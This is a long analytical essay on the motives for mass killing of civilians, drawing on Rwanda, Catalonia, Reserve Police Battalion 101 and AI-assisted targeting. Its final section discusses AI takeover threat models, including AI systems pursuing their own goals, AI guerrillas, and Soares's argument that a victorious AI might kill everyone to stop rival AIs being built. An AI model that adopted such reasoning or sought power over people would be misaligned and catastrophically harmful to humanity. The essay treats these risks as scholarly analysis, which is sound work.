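Not everyone involved has to believe these claims. A police officer who doubts that a minority is plotting treason may still arrest its members because refusing would end his career. But only the ideology explains why he was ordered to arrest them.

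In August 2017 militants from the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar, attacked about 30 police posts and killed around a dozen members of the security forces. The army then killed thousands of Rohingya and drove about 700,000 into Bangladesh. Leader Maynard cites interviews with people in Myanmar who defended this treatment of the Rohingya. One, an official in a village that kept Muslims out, admitted that he had never met a Muslim and thanked Facebook for "true information". Most of these people had little personal stake in the region, so self-interest is a poor explanation for their views. But the interviews are better evidence of why the public supported the army than of why the army acted. The generals knew far more about how weak the militants were, and may have had other reasons to want the Rohingya gone.

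Leader Maynard's argument about decision-makers starts from the risks of mass killing. Stalin's purge of the Red Army in the 1930s, for example, left it badly weakened when Germany invaded. Leader Maynard argues that for almost any crisis, an explanation of why a rational government would kill civilians is no more plausible than an explanation of why it would not. If so, circumstances alone do not determine whether a government kills civilians, and the beliefs of the faction in power may decide it.

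Scholars often explain two of Leader Maynard's four case studies, Guatemala and the Allied bombing of German and Japanese cities, by strategy alone. In 1941 Britain could not land an army in Europe, and its bombers could rarely hit a factory at night. Downes's theory explains why Britain wanted some other way to hurt Germany. But British air officers had argued since the 1920s that bombing would break a nation's morale, and many still believed it after German bombing had failed to break Britain's. Leader Maynard judges that the killing was far out of proportion to any benefit. A government with different beliefs about air power could have sent more of its bombers to protect its Atlantic convoys.

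But all four cases are mass killings. Leader Maynard discusses crises that ended without mass killing but does not give any of them a full case study. Hardline ideas might have been just as common in countries where governments did not commit mass killings.

### Crises that did not become genocides

The political scientist Scott Straus argued in *Retreating from the Brink* (2012) that genocide scholars needed to study "negative cases", crises in which their theories would predict genocide but none occurred. His *Making and Unmaking Nations* (2015) compares Rwanda and Sudan, whose governments committed genocide, with Côte d'Ivoire, Mali and Senegal, whose governments did not.

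Straus gives a large role to "founding narratives", the stories a country's leaders tell about what the nation is and whom it belongs to. The politicians who led Rwanda to independence in 1962 described it as the country of the Hutu majority, newly freed from Tutsi rule. When a mostly Tutsi rebel army invaded in 1990, extremists could use this story to present every Tutsi as an accomplice. Félix Houphouët-Boigny, who led Côte d'Ivoire from 1960 to 1993, described the country as a home for many peoples and welcomed immigrants. Later politicians promoted a narrower idea of who was truly Ivorian, and in 2002 rebels seized the country's northern half. Government forces and militias killed northerners and immigrants during that war and again after a disputed election in 2010, but the government did not try to destroy either group.

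Narratives are only part of the explanation. *Killing Campaigns*, a short account of the project, also reports that leaders were more willing to use mass violence, and the public more willing to accept it, when a war made them feel more threatened. Some kinds of economy gave leaders a reason for restraint. Farms in Côte d'Ivoire, the world's largest cocoa producer, relied heavily on migrants from the north and from neighboring Burkina Faso, whom Houphouët-Boigny had encouraged to come partly because the plantations needed workers. His inclusive story about the nation may therefore have come partly from its need for labor, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the narrative from that of the economy.

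The five crises also differed in how much danger they posed to the government. Rwanda's rebels had come close to the capital in 1993, while the separatists in Senegal's Casamance region never threatened to take the country. A strategic theorist could say that Senegal's leaders had less reason to kill civilians than Rwanda's did. Côte d'Ivoire is a better match for Rwanda because its rebels held so much territory, but French and UN troops stood between the two sides.

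*Scott Straus, Making and Unmaking Nations* (Turner 2018), a review of the book, finds its use of negative cases (countries that avoided genocide) convincing but objects that Straus seems to take interviews with members of the elite at face value. This matters most in the negative cases, where politicians may like to credit their own tolerance for the outcome. Straus's comparison makes a good case that founding narratives influence what governments do in a crisis, but five countries are too few to estimate how much.

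### Killing behind the lines in Catalonia

Straus and Leader Maynard mostly explain the decisions of national leaders, but in the Spanish Civil War of 1936–39, the killing of civilians also depended a good deal on the victims' neighbors. General Francisco Franco's right-wing rebels fought the elected Republican government and its left-wing allies. Historians estimate that Franco's side deliberately killed about 84,000 civilians and the left about 38,000. Many died far behind the front, in towns that one side fully controlled, so armies could not have killed them to reach hidden guerrillas.

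The political scientist Laia Balcells begins her 2017 book *Rivalry and Revenge* with a puzzle from La Cerdanya, a district on the French border. There was no fighting in the area, and the same anarchist militiamen patrolled it under a single leader from July 1936 to May 1937. They executed more than 30 people in Puigcerdà, the main town, but only three in Bellver, the second largest place. They killed four people in Das, a village of about 200, and nobody in Llívia, a village of similar size.

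Balcells argues that the militiamen needed local help. Members of Puigcerdà's council arrested right-wingers and told the militia where to find others, while the authorities in Bellver resisted the militia. The left had narrowly won the February 1936 election in Puigcerdà but dominated Bellver. Local politicians had the most to gain from killing where the two sides were nearly equal, because a few deaths could decide who ran the town after the war. Krcmaric writes in a note on the book that where one side is far ahead, the motive or the means to change the balance is missing.

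Balcells's 2010 article, also titled *Rivalry and Revenge*, tests this on executions in all 1,062 municipalities of Catalonia. The left held nearly the whole region until Franco's army conquered it in early 1939, so most towns lived under one side and then the other. The averages imply about 8,000 killings by the left and 3,000 by the right. Balcells measured how close each town's 1936 vote had been with an index:

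competition = 1 − ((L − R)/100)²

L and R are the left's and the right's percentages of the vote. An even split scores 1, a 70–30 split scores 0.84, and a town that voted entirely for one side scores 0. In places where killing occurred, the expected number of leftist killings was about a quarter higher with an even split than with a 70–30 split, after accounting for population, union membership, terrain and closeness to the front.

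A close vote did not predict whether the left killed anyone at all. In many towns the left killed only the priest. Ideology explains those deaths better than local rivalry does, because killing the priest had become a kind of revolutionary obligation that local leftists found hard to avoid even when they spared the rich and other right-wingers.

When Franco's forces arrived, they too relied on residents to draw up lists of suspects, and people could denounce neighbors for "blood crimes" committed under the left. A close vote in 1936 still predicted more killing, but an increase of one standard deviation in the index now raised the expected number of killings by 17 percent, down from about 25 percent for leftist killings. An increase of one standard deviation in earlier leftist killings raised the expected number of rightist killings by 355 percent.

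That comparison exaggerates the difference for an ordinary town. The left killed 2,328 people in one municipality but fewer than eight in the average one, so a standard deviation is around 80 deaths. Each killing by the left raised the expected number of rightist killings by 1.9 percent, and ten more raised it by about 20 percent, close to the effect of an even vote. Earlier violence had more effect on whether the right killed anyone at all, since each leftist killing roughly halved the odds that a town would escape rightist killings.

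Balcells also compared towns where the 1936 vote had been about 56–44 or closer. The right killed an average of 0.5 people per town in the 143 towns where the left had killed at most one person, and 6.6 in the 81 where the left had killed at least four. Larger towns would tend to have more killings by both sides, and this comparison does not adjust for town size, but the regressions do.

Revenge is a natural explanation for the pattern, and many local histories describe people acting on it. But Balcells points out that residents who had helped the left to kill had also shown that they were committed opponents, so even an unemotional occupier would have looked for them first. The statistics cannot separate this reason from revenge. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Dynamics of Violence in Conventional Civil Wars* reports that Balcells also found more direct killing where rival groups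 were evenly matched in Côte d'Ivoire's civil war, so local rivalry could evidently lead to killing even in a country that avoided genocide.

The Catalan case therefore does not simply favor ideological explanations over strategic ones. Like strategic theorists, Balcells assumes that people mostly pursue their own interests. But the local politicians in this account wanted power over their own towns, a motive not covered by theories about winning the war or annexing land. Revenge can also motivate killing even after the killers no longer expect to gain from it.

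### Common hatred, rare killing

Defenders of strategic explanations reply that hatred is common and mass killing is rare. Suppose that groups hate each other in 40 of 100 countries, and that mass killing occurs in three of those 40 and nowhere else. Hatred would then be necessary for mass killing, but a prediction of mass killing wherever there was hatred would be wrong in 37 of the 40 countries.

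Fearon and Laitin (2000), in *Violence and the Social Construction of Ethnic Identity*, reviewed a group of books on ethnic conflict to see which explanations their evidence supported. The most common explanation was that political elites provoked large-scale ethnic violence to gain or keep power. In several cases, these elites were competing with moderates in their own ethnic group. The books contained less evidence that particular cultures, or ways of talking about ethnicity, had led to the violence.

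This argument is strong against explanations of mass killing by ancient hatreds, but weaker against Leader Maynard, who also finds surprisingly little evidence of longstanding hatred in most cases. It also counts against purely strategic explanations, because guerrilla wars are common too, yet Balcells and Kalyvas found that high levels of violence against civilians were uncommon even in those wars.

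Those who stress ideology add that leaders in the same strategic situation have made different choices. The three empires that Bulutgil compared in the First World War are one example, though they also differed in other ways. Leutwein and Trotha are a better example because they faced the same Herero rebellion in the same colony. They had different ideas about what the colony was for, which is largely why they disagreed about whether to destroy the Herero.

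The Rwandan genocide is also hard to explain as a way to win a war. According to de Waal, Meierhenrich and Zilkic (2012), in *How Mass Atrocities End*, the government diverted military resources from fighting the rebels to killing Tutsi civilians. The rebels won within about three months. The killing makes more sense as part of the struggle for power that Fearon and Laitin describe, since the extremists also murdered moderate Hutu politicians, including the prime minister, at the start. But that struggle does not explain why they kept hunting Tutsi children while losing the war. De Waal and colleagues conclude that the regime pursued extermination for its own sake, as the Nazis did, and warn that these two genocides have had too much influence on how people think about mass atrocities in general.

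The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Leader Maynard quotes Valentino's view that leaders use mass killing to "counter what they see as their most dangerous threats", and ideology can shape what leaders see as a threat. The camps still disagree about how much leaders' perceptions depend on their circumstances and how much on ideas they held before the crisis. To test this, researchers need evidence of those ideas from before the killing began. Otherwise they may infer a murderous ideology from the murders themselves. Leader Maynard says that the main justifications came before the killing in the cases he studied. Together with the contrast between Leutwein and Trotha, this is good evidence that strategic circumstances alone do not explain who kills.

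### When the threat is mistaken

Each of the main motives for killing civilians depends on what leaders believe. They may be wrong about whether hunger will make an enemy give in, whether people on conquered land will rebel, or which villages are feeding guerrillas.

The model of Esteban and colleagues can show how much such a mistake might matter. In the example in which a group's work is worth nothing, buying off a group with a 1 percent chance of winning a war would cost the ruler 2.8. A ruler who wrongly thought the group had an even chance would expect to pay 140. Suppose the expense of killing the group, foreign sanctions and the ruler's own revulsion would add up to a loss of 50. The misinformed ruler would then kill a group that a well-informed ruler would let live, although the group is equally weak in both cases.

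People may therefore be in danger even if they have no weapons and no wish to fight. In the summer of 1915 the Ottoman government deported Armenians from Ankara, hundreds of kilometers from the Russian front. Better information might have saved some of them, but only if officials had been willing to accept it.

Killing people in the mistaken belief that they are a threat can also make them a threat. Massacres drove Maya to join Guatemala's guerrillas, and officers who had exaggerated the threat could then point to the new recruits as proof that they had been right.

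## What restrains killers, and what machines change

Leaders who decide to kill civilians need other people to do the killing, and some of them may refuse. Foreign governments may also punish the leaders. Leaders would not have to persuade machines, but replacing soldiers with machines could also change how often leaders want to attack civilians.

### Refusal in Reserve Police Battalion 101

On July 13, 1942, the roughly 500 men of Germany's Reserve Police Battalion 101 arrived in the Polish village of Józefów with orders to shoot around 1,500 Jewish women, children and old people. Most of the men were middle-aged draftees from Hamburg, many of them dock workers or truck drivers, and only about a quarter of the rank and file belonged to the Nazi Party. In *One Day in Jozefow*, the historian Christopher Browning (1991) reconstructed what happened from postwar interrogations of 210 former members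 of the battalion.

Its commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, had tears in his eyes when he explained the task. He offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it, and about a dozen stepped forward. During the day others asked their sergeants for different work, loitered near the trucks or missed their victims on purpose, but most kept shooting until evening.

Browning estimates that 10 to 20 percent of Battalion 101 avoided killing. His later lecture, *Revisiting the Holocaust Perpetrators* (2011), compares this with a German police post in the Belarusian town of Mir. Oswald Rufeisen, a Jewish teenager who worked there as an interpreter under a false identity, recalled that four of the thirteen policemen took no part in killing Jews and that nobody bothered them about it. The estimate for Battalion 101 rests on the killers' testimony, and Rufeisen's account supports it because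 he had no reason to make excuses for the Germans.

Many defendants claimed after the war that they would have faced terrible punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians, but over several decades their lawyers could not find one documented case of such punishment. One man who would not shoot at Józefów got extra guard duty and no promotion. A lieutenant who openly opposed the killings went home to Hamburg that November, and the police later promoted him. He and another man who refused said they had businesses at home and did not need a police career. Some of those who shot said they had not wanted to look like cowards.

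But the battalion still killed the people it had orders to kill. Browning knows of no other commander who so openly invited his men to stay out of a massacre, and concludes that "Trapp's extraordinary offer did not matter." One company did its shooting in two squads of about 35, so the battalion could have excused most of its men and still carried out the killings, though more slowly.

Reluctance also wore off. In July 1941, a Bremen reserve policeman in another battalion wrote to his wife that he gave bread to his two Jewish servants. A month later he told her about mass shootings and asked her not to mention them to their eldest daughter. He soon filmed an execution and wrote that the film would be of great interest to their children.

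The SS reduced its need for shooters by developing gas vans and death camps, partly because shooting women and children was hard on its men. Browning notes that the camps needed very few staff. Rounding people up still took a lot of men. After Józefów, Battalion 101 more often forced people onto trains to the Treblinka death camp, and its members later spoke of this work as though they had hardly been involved. According to an Illinois State University report on another of Browning's lectures, the battalion of only about 450 men shot 39,000 Jews and deported 44,000 to Treblinka over 16 months.

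Refusal has protected people when the person refusing was hard to replace or when many refused together. The officer who refused to expel the people of Nazareth in 1948 was in command there. In Petrograd in March 1917, soldiers mutinied the day after their regiment fired on demonstrators. Other regiments joined them, and the tsar abdicated within the week.

### How many people took part in Rwanda

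Estimates of how many people took part in the Rwandan genocide used to range from tens of thousands to three million, which would have been every Hutu adult in the country. Straus (2004), in *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?*, based a new estimate on interviews with 210 convicted prisoners who had confessed. He counted anyone who joined an attack meant to kill or seriously injure civilians, even if that person did not strike a blow.

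Straus asked the prisoners how many people had been in their group and how many "cellules", the smallest local units of government, those people came from. The average was 22 attackers per cellule. He judged that genocide had taken place in about 5,852 cellules:

22 × 5,852 ≈ 129,000

This covers only one attack in each place. Because the groups changed from day to day, Straus raised the average to between 30 and 35 people per cellule. He then added 10,000 soldiers and militiamen and subtracted a small number for districts with few attacks. The result was 175,000 to 210,000 people, or 14 to 17 percent of Hutu men aged 18 to 54. He acknowledges that the adjustments are partly guesswork.

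Later court records support the estimate. Nyseth Nzitatira, Edgerton and Frizzell (2023), in *Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda*, matched records from about 1.6 million trials in Rwanda's community courts. They found that the courts convicted 229,000 to 234,000 people of violent crimes, and more than 600,000 others only of property crimes such as looting.

A very large number of people took part, but most Hutu men did not, and the genocide still killed at least 500,000 people in about a hundred days. A much smaller group may have done most of the killing. The prisoners Straus interviewed admitted to an average of 0.7 killings each. If 180,000 ordinary participants killed at that rate, they killed 126,000 people, and perhaps 20,000 soldiers, militiamen and zealots killed the other 374,000 or so, about 19 each. Straus offers these figures only as an illustration. Prisoners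 may have understated how many people they killed, which would make the smaller group's share look too large.

Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues find that violence was less concentrated, with 11 percent of violent offenders responsible for a quarter of the violent crimes. But they count crimes rather than deaths, and a soldier who threw grenades into a crowded church could kill dozens of people in one attack.

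Firearms and grenades had already made a small number of willing killers very dangerous. Armed machines could reduce the number needed further, but the people who remained might be harder to replace. Suppose an automated force could not operate without ten particular engineers, and each had a 20 percent chance of refusing to help with a massacre. The chance that all ten would cooperate is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. This assumes that the engineers decide independently, which Browning's evidence on conformity makes doubtful, and that the government did not pick them for their loyalty. The government would also have a strong reason to train substitutes.

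### Punishment by allies and trade partners

States that signed the main treaties on the conduct of war killed no fewer civilians than other states, but it seems to matter whether their partners had signed. *Third-Party Actors and the Intentional Targeting of Civilians in War* (Appel and Prorok, 2018) covers all interstate wars from 1900 to 2003 and finds that states killed fewer civilians when most of their allies and trade partners had ratified treaties against deliberately targeting noncombatants.

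Appel and Prorok's explanation is that a government at war expects such partners to punish it for killing civilians, and has a lot to lose if they do. An earlier article, *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, makes a similar argument about democratic countries outside the war. These findings are correlations, though, and countries that trade heavily with treaty members may be more restrained for other reasons.

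German submarine warfare in the First World War shows how the threat of punishment by another country can restrain killing for a time. In May 1915 a submarine sank the British liner *Lusitania*, killing about 1,200 people, 128 of them Americans. After further sinkings and American protests, Germany promised to stop attacking passenger liners without warning. In February 1917 it resumed sinking ships without warning. Its leaders still expected the United States to punish them, but now thought they could starve Britain into peace before American troops reached Europe.

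Replacing soldiers with machines does not by itself weaken this restraint, because foreign suppliers can withhold chips and batteries from an army that imports them.

### Gartzke's argument that war has to hurt

In *Blood and robots* (2019), the political scientist Erik Gartzke argues that automation will make armies more likely to attack civilians, even though machines could in principle fight a war in which nobody dies.

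His argument starts from a common theory of why wars happen. Fighting is wasteful, so two governments that agreed on how a war would end could both do better by settling on those terms without fighting. But each knows more than the other about its own military strength and its resolve, or how much it is willing to suffer for what is in dispute, and each has a reason to exaggerate both. Fighting exposes the bluffs, because a government that keeps fighting as it loses soldiers shows that it cares about the outcome.

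Battles between machines would still show which side had the stronger army, but they would show less about each side's resolve, because a government that risks only machines is not risking what it values most. Gartzke therefore expects wars to become more frequent, because governments would risk less by starting them, and also longer and less decisive.

An example with invented numbers shows why wars fought by machines might last longer. Suppose a government will spend up to 50 to win a dispute it cares little about, and up to 500 to win one it cares about deeply. If each month of war costs 40, a government that cares little gives up in the second month, so an enemy still fighting in the third has shown that it cares deeply. If machines reduce the cost to 2 a month, learning this takes more than two years of fighting. Either side could shorten that time by making the war more painful.

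Gartzke considers a war in which only one side has machines. The weaker side would gain little by destroying them, because its enemy could build more. It would have to hurt people, and if it could find none on the battlefield, it would turn to bombing and terrorism elsewhere. After fighters loyal to a Somali warlord killed 18 American soldiers in Mogadishu in 1993, President Clinton decided to withdraw. He probably would not have done so over the loss of 18 robots.

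If both sides fought with machines, one would eventually lose its robot army, but its government could reject the winner's terms and start rebuilding. The winner could then destroy the loser's factories. Gartzke thinks that if the loser still refused, the winner would be tempted to attack its people, since nothing else would hurt enough. Britain and the United States built heavy bombers in the hope of avoiding another war in the trenches. When they found that the bombers could rarely hit a factory, they bombed cities.

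Automation could also change how governments treat their own people. Gartzke suggests that rulers gave ordinary people the vote partly because they needed their labor and found them hard to coerce. Machines that could cheaply patrol a foreign city could also patrol cities at home, and they would not mutiny as the soldiers in Petrograd did.

### Would machines be cheap to lose?

Gartzke has no direct evidence for these predictions, because no war has ever been fought without human combatants. He assumes, among other things, that governments will not much mind losing machines.

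Gartzke accepts that losing machines reveals resolve as long as their owner values them, but replies that armies use machines because they would rather lose them than soldiers. This is true of a small drone, but much less true of the power plants, chip factories and data centers that an automated army would need. A government might give in to save those. It might also keep its most valuable machines out of battle, as Britain and Germany mostly did with their great fleets in the First World War. Gartzke concedes that this might protect civilians, although it could also bring human soldiers back to the battlefield or deter the war.

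A second premise is that the winner needs the loser to agree. Gartzke's example is Saddam Hussein, who refused to leave Kuwait in 1991 through weeks of bombing. But the war ended when ground troops drove the Iraqi army out in four days, and the American-led coalition did not have to start killing civilians to get its way. Gartzke himself expects robots to make occupying territory much cheaper, which has always taken large numbers of soldiers. A winner that could take what it wanted would have less reason to hurt people to make their government agree. But it would then have to control a population that might resist, which has been a reason for killing civilians in many other wars.

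The argument also conflicts with Downes's account, in which governments attack civilians to avoid losing more soldiers. A government losing only robots could let a stalemate continue for years. The Allied bombing fits Downes's theory at least as well as Gartzke's. Victors have sometimes killed or expelled people to stop a defeated enemy from raising a new army. Gartzke notes that this motive would also weaken, because such killings and expulsions would achieve little if the enemy's army came from its factories.

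Whether automation makes leaders more or less willing to attack civilians probably depends on who has the machines. Two automated armies could fight for a long time without either government becoming desperate. A human army fighting robots would lose people in every battle and could hurt its enemy only by attacking away from the battlefield. Gartzke's argument is most convincing for this kind of war, in which the side without machines has the strongest reason to target civilians.

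### The case for machines that follow the law

Soldiers also kill civilians when nobody has told them to. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than people. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has confirmed that someone is armed. It does not panic or avenge dead friends. It could also record what the soldiers around it did. Arkin proposed building in an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack the law forbids.

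Human soldiers do not set a very high standard for treating civilians. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat all noncombatants with dignity and respect, and about one in ten admitted mistreating some. Anger and fear contribute to much worse crimes. After the Bremen policeman's unit took casualties, his comrades wanted to shoot every Russian. The German lieutenant near Caiazzo had a farmhouse's occupants shot because of a flare. A robot could have gone in to see who was there, at no risk to any soldier.

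Arkin's case is weaker when the killing is policy. The policemen at Józefów killed under orders, not in panic. A machine with a working ethical governor would not have carried out the order, and fear of looking like a coward would not have affected it. But a government planning such a massacre would not buy machines with a governor, or would have its engineers remove it. The safeguard works only if someone outside the chain of command can inspect the software and prevent changes to it.

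The law also leaves hard judgments to whoever applies it. For example, there is no agreed formula for when bystander deaths are excessive compared with the expected military gain. Governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on November 21, 2026, to begin drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, but did not decide whether the rules would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

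### Speed, error and intent in AI-assisted targeting

Most of the evidence so far concerns software that helps people choose targets. The United States used such software on the first day of the 2026 war on Iran, when it hit about one target every 86 seconds. Analysts can work on many targets at once, so each target may have received more than 86 seconds of attention, but apparently nobody noticed that the information about the school in Minab was outdated.

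Faster targeting can lead to more mistaken strikes even if the software is more accurate than people. Suppose an army working by hand hits 100 targets a day and gets 5 percent wrong, or five mistakes. With software it hits 1,000 a day and gets 2 percent wrong, or 20 mistakes. The software would make civilians safer only if the army did not greatly increase the number of strikes, or if the faster pace ended the war much sooner.

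The most detailed account of such a system concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its partner Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a program called Lavender, which scored people on how likely they were to be militants. The officers said it marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. They said the army knew it was wrong about one time in ten, or about 3,700 people if that rate held for the whole list. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was male. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

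According to the same officers, the army at first allowed strikes that would kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each low-ranking militant. If so, many of the militants' relatives and neighbors would have died even if the software's list had been perfectly accurate, because commanders had decided in advance to accept those deaths. The officers do not describe a policy of seeking out civilians to kill, but a limit that high is hard to reconcile with the rule that civilian deaths must not be excessive.

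The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported in August 2025 that an Israeli military database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of that May. Gaza's health ministry had counted around 53,000 deaths by then, so named fighters made up about 17 percent of the dead. The military disputed the figures, and the database would have missed unidentified fighters. It also does not show which strikes relied on AI, so nobody can tell from these totals how many victims would have died without AI.

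More accurate information might have saved the pupils in Minab, but not the people whom drone pilots hunted in Kherson. Investigators therefore need to know what commanders ordered, how many civilian deaths they allowed, and how often the software was wrong. Targeting systems can record all this. Browning had to work out who had refused at Józefów from what policemen remembered more than twenty years later. With targeting logs, investigators could see who approved each strike and how long they took, if governments kept the logs and let outsiders read them.

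## Which motives would remain for factions that need no human labor

Suppose machines do all the farming, manufacturing and fighting, so that people's work is worth nothing to any faction. The economic reasons for keeping people alive then disappear, along with some of the military reasons for killing them. Whether a faction would still kill civilians on purpose depends mostly on four things:

- whether the civilians can still fight, commit sabotage or hide people who do
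- whether an enemy of the faction cares what happens to them
- whether they occupy land or use energy that the faction wants
- whether the faction's own leaders care about them

Some AI-empowered factions would be governments or companies whose human leaders use AI as a tool, and others might be AI systems pursuing their own goals. Human leaders nearly always care about some people, if only their families and supporters, but an AI system might care about nobody. Past wars can only suggest how either kind would behave.

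| Motive for killing civilians | What keeps it alive without human labor | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Making an enemy give in | The enemy's leaders care about the civilians or fear them | An enemy that is indifferent to them |
| Clearing land | The faction wants the land and expects trouble from its inhabitants, or needs the space | Inhabitants who are loyal or harmless and take up little room |
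| Defeating hidden fighters | Civilians can shelter, supply or inform the fighters | Fighters who need no human help |
| Avoiding having to share wealth | Civilians might rebel, or they use up resources | Civilians who are harmless and cheap to support |
| Hatred or revenge | Leaders want the civilians dead | Different leaders |

### Hurting people to make an enemy give in

When Britain blockaded Germany in 1915, it hoped that hungry Germans would produce less and might turn against the Kaiser. If machines had grown Germany's food and made its shells, only the second hope would have made sense. A desperate faction could still have a reason to attack civilians, but only if the civilians' government cared about them or had to fear them. A dictator with automated police might neither care about civilians nor fear them, but a democracy with an automated economy would be easier to coerce because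 its voters could still demand concessions.

An army that wanted to cripple an automated enemy would attack power plants, chip factories and data centers instead of workers. Many civilians could still die, even though the attacker would gain nothing from their deaths. Water pumps and hospitals depend on the same power plants, and data centers may stand inside cities, as the philosopher Simon Goldstein points out in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*

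*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) presents invented scenarios in which AI could lead to the death of nearly everyone. In one, robotics companies with self-sufficient factories end up at war with governments. A company that fears destruction releases drones carrying a deadly pathogen. It has a vaccine for its own staff and hopes to use the vaccine to bargain as well. The bargaining fails, and most people die within months.

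The story is only an illustration, but the company's motive is familiar. The company is losing, cannot win by ordinary means, and has enemies who care about the people it threatens. Because its factories need no outside workers or customers, it also gives up much less than an ordinary company would by infecting everyone else.

AI systems fighting for themselves could threaten people in the same way, since human governments would care about the victims. If two AI systems were at war and neither cared about people, neither would gain anything by threatening them. If one did care, its rival would have a reason to take people hostage, though the system that cared would also have a reason to defend them.

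### Clearing land

A conqueror that needs no workers or taxpayers has less reason to keep the inhabitants of annexed land. It may also have less reason to fear them if machines can patrol their towns cheaply. Whether it removes them depends on how much trouble they can still cause and on what it wants the land for. A faction that wants a port or a mine can fence it off and leave everyone else in place, but one that wants to cover whole regions with solar panels and factories has a reason to move people even if they are harmless.

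Machines would also remove a practical obstacle to clearing land of its residents. McNamee found that states that want to replace a population have often struggled to get enough settlers. An automated faction could use the empty land without settlers and keep the former residents out with drones, as Russian pilots have partly done along the Dnipro.

People need little food energy, but growing that food takes a great deal of land. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need less than one terawatt in food, compared with the roughly 20 terawatts humanity now uses in total. But farming takes up more than a third of the world's land. A faction that wanted as much of this land as possible for other uses could still feed people from a much smaller area, especially if they ate less meat, but it might never make the effort if it did not care whether they lived.

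In another of their stories, Critch and Tsimerman describe how people could starve without anyone intending it, unlike in a blockade meant to starve them. Robots take over nearly all work and become most of the world's consumers. Solar panels then become more profitable than crops in region after region, and people starve as farming disappears.

The difference is harder to maintain once everyone can see what is happening. A faction that keeps covering fields while people starve is at least reckless. In the story, some people attack the machines, which then kill them "as pests". Critch and Tsimerman still classify the whole event as unintentional, but those killings are deliberate, and their motive is much the same as that of the settlers who attacked Aboriginal people for killing cattle. The owners of an industrial process may start it without wishing to harm anyone, then have a reason to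 kill as soon as its victims resist.

Human leaders could usually expel people instead of killing them, if there was somewhere for them to go. Expulsion would become harder as automated industry spread. Leaders who cared even slightly about the inhabitants could also set some land aside for them. If AI systems were acting for themselves, what happened to the inhabitants would depend almost entirely on whether the systems cared about them even slightly.

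### Finding hidden opponents

Machines do not need villagers to feed them, so an automated guerrilla force would depend less on civilians than the Boer commandos did. Civilians could still hide drones in barns, supply electricity and spare parts, photograph targets or cut cables. As long as this help made a difference, the opposing army would have a reason to attack the population. Burning villages would not weaken a force that could hide and repair itself without help.

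The end of the need for labor makes indiscriminate killing cheaper, while better surveillance makes it less useful. A small calculation shows how the two interact. Suppose that each person who helps the guerrillas does 1,000 worth of damage to a faction, and that killing anyone has drawbacks worth 10, such as foreign sanctions. The faction gains by killing a person if:

1,000 × (chance that the person helps the guerrillas) > 10 + (value of the person's work)

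If each person's work is worth 100, the faction gains from killing someone only when that person is more than 11 percent likely to be a helper. If the work is worth nothing, the threshold falls to 1 percent.

In the earlier example, 200 of the 10,000 people in a district help the guerrillas. Without information about individuals, the army must treat everyone as 2 percent likely to be a helper. The imperfect surveillance system flags 670 people, each of whom is 27 percent likely to be a helper. For everyone else, the likelihood is only 0.2 percent.

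| What the army knows | Work worth 100 per person | Work worth nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about individuals | Kills nobody | Kills all 10,000 |
| Whom the system has flagged | Kills 670 | Kills 670 |

Without surveillance, the district's survival depends entirely on the value of its labor. With surveillance, labor makes no difference in this example, and the army kills the 670 people flagged, most of whom have done nothing. If the drawbacks of killing fell from 10 to below about 2, a faction that did not need workers would gain by killing even the people the system had cleared. Surveillance therefore protects people only if the faction would lose something by killing them.

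The calculation leaves out arrest, which might remove a suspect as effectively as killing. It also leaves out that massacres tend to drive recruits to the enemy, as they did in Guatemala. A sensible faction that considered both would kill fewer people.

AI systems could be the guerrillas in a war with people. Goldstein thinks such a war might be a civil war, in which loosely coordinated AI systems disrupt a human government from inside its own country. The AI systems would need computers and electricity, so the government might start to suspect the people who own or repair the equipment, much as the British suspected Boer farmers of helping guerrillas. The government could then kill civilians for helping the AI systems.

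An AI system that had already won might kill people to prevent something worse than sabotage. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that people who have built one superintelligent AI could build another, which might be a serious rival. He suggests that killing everyone is probably easier than monitoring people who are trying to evade detection. In the calculation above, the damage from a rival would be far greater than 1,000, so even a tiny chance that someone was helping to build one would be enough to justify killing that person.

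One reply to Soares was that an AI civilization could assign several superintelligent police to every human using very few of its resources. People would also need chip factories and large amounts of electricity to build a rival AI, and both are hard to hide. The argument for killing everyone is therefore strongest just after a takeover, before the AI has secured the factories and set up its monitoring.

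### Citizens whose government no longer needs them

Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to function. Workers can strike, soldiers can refuse to shoot, and taxpayers can withhold money. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions could drift away from human interests without anyone staging a coup. Losing influence over the economy would also make it harder for people to keep their influence over politics and culture, and vice versa. The paper warns that the loss could be permanent and could end in a catastrophe for humanity.

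Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a similar argument by comparing AI with oil. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money through taxes and profits, and because they can help to remove leaders from power by voting or rebelling. A government that gets its money from oil has less need for educated and healthy taxpayers. They expect AI to weaken the incentive to look after people more than oil does, since oil runs out and its owners still need some workers, guards and officials. One sign to watch is where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's.

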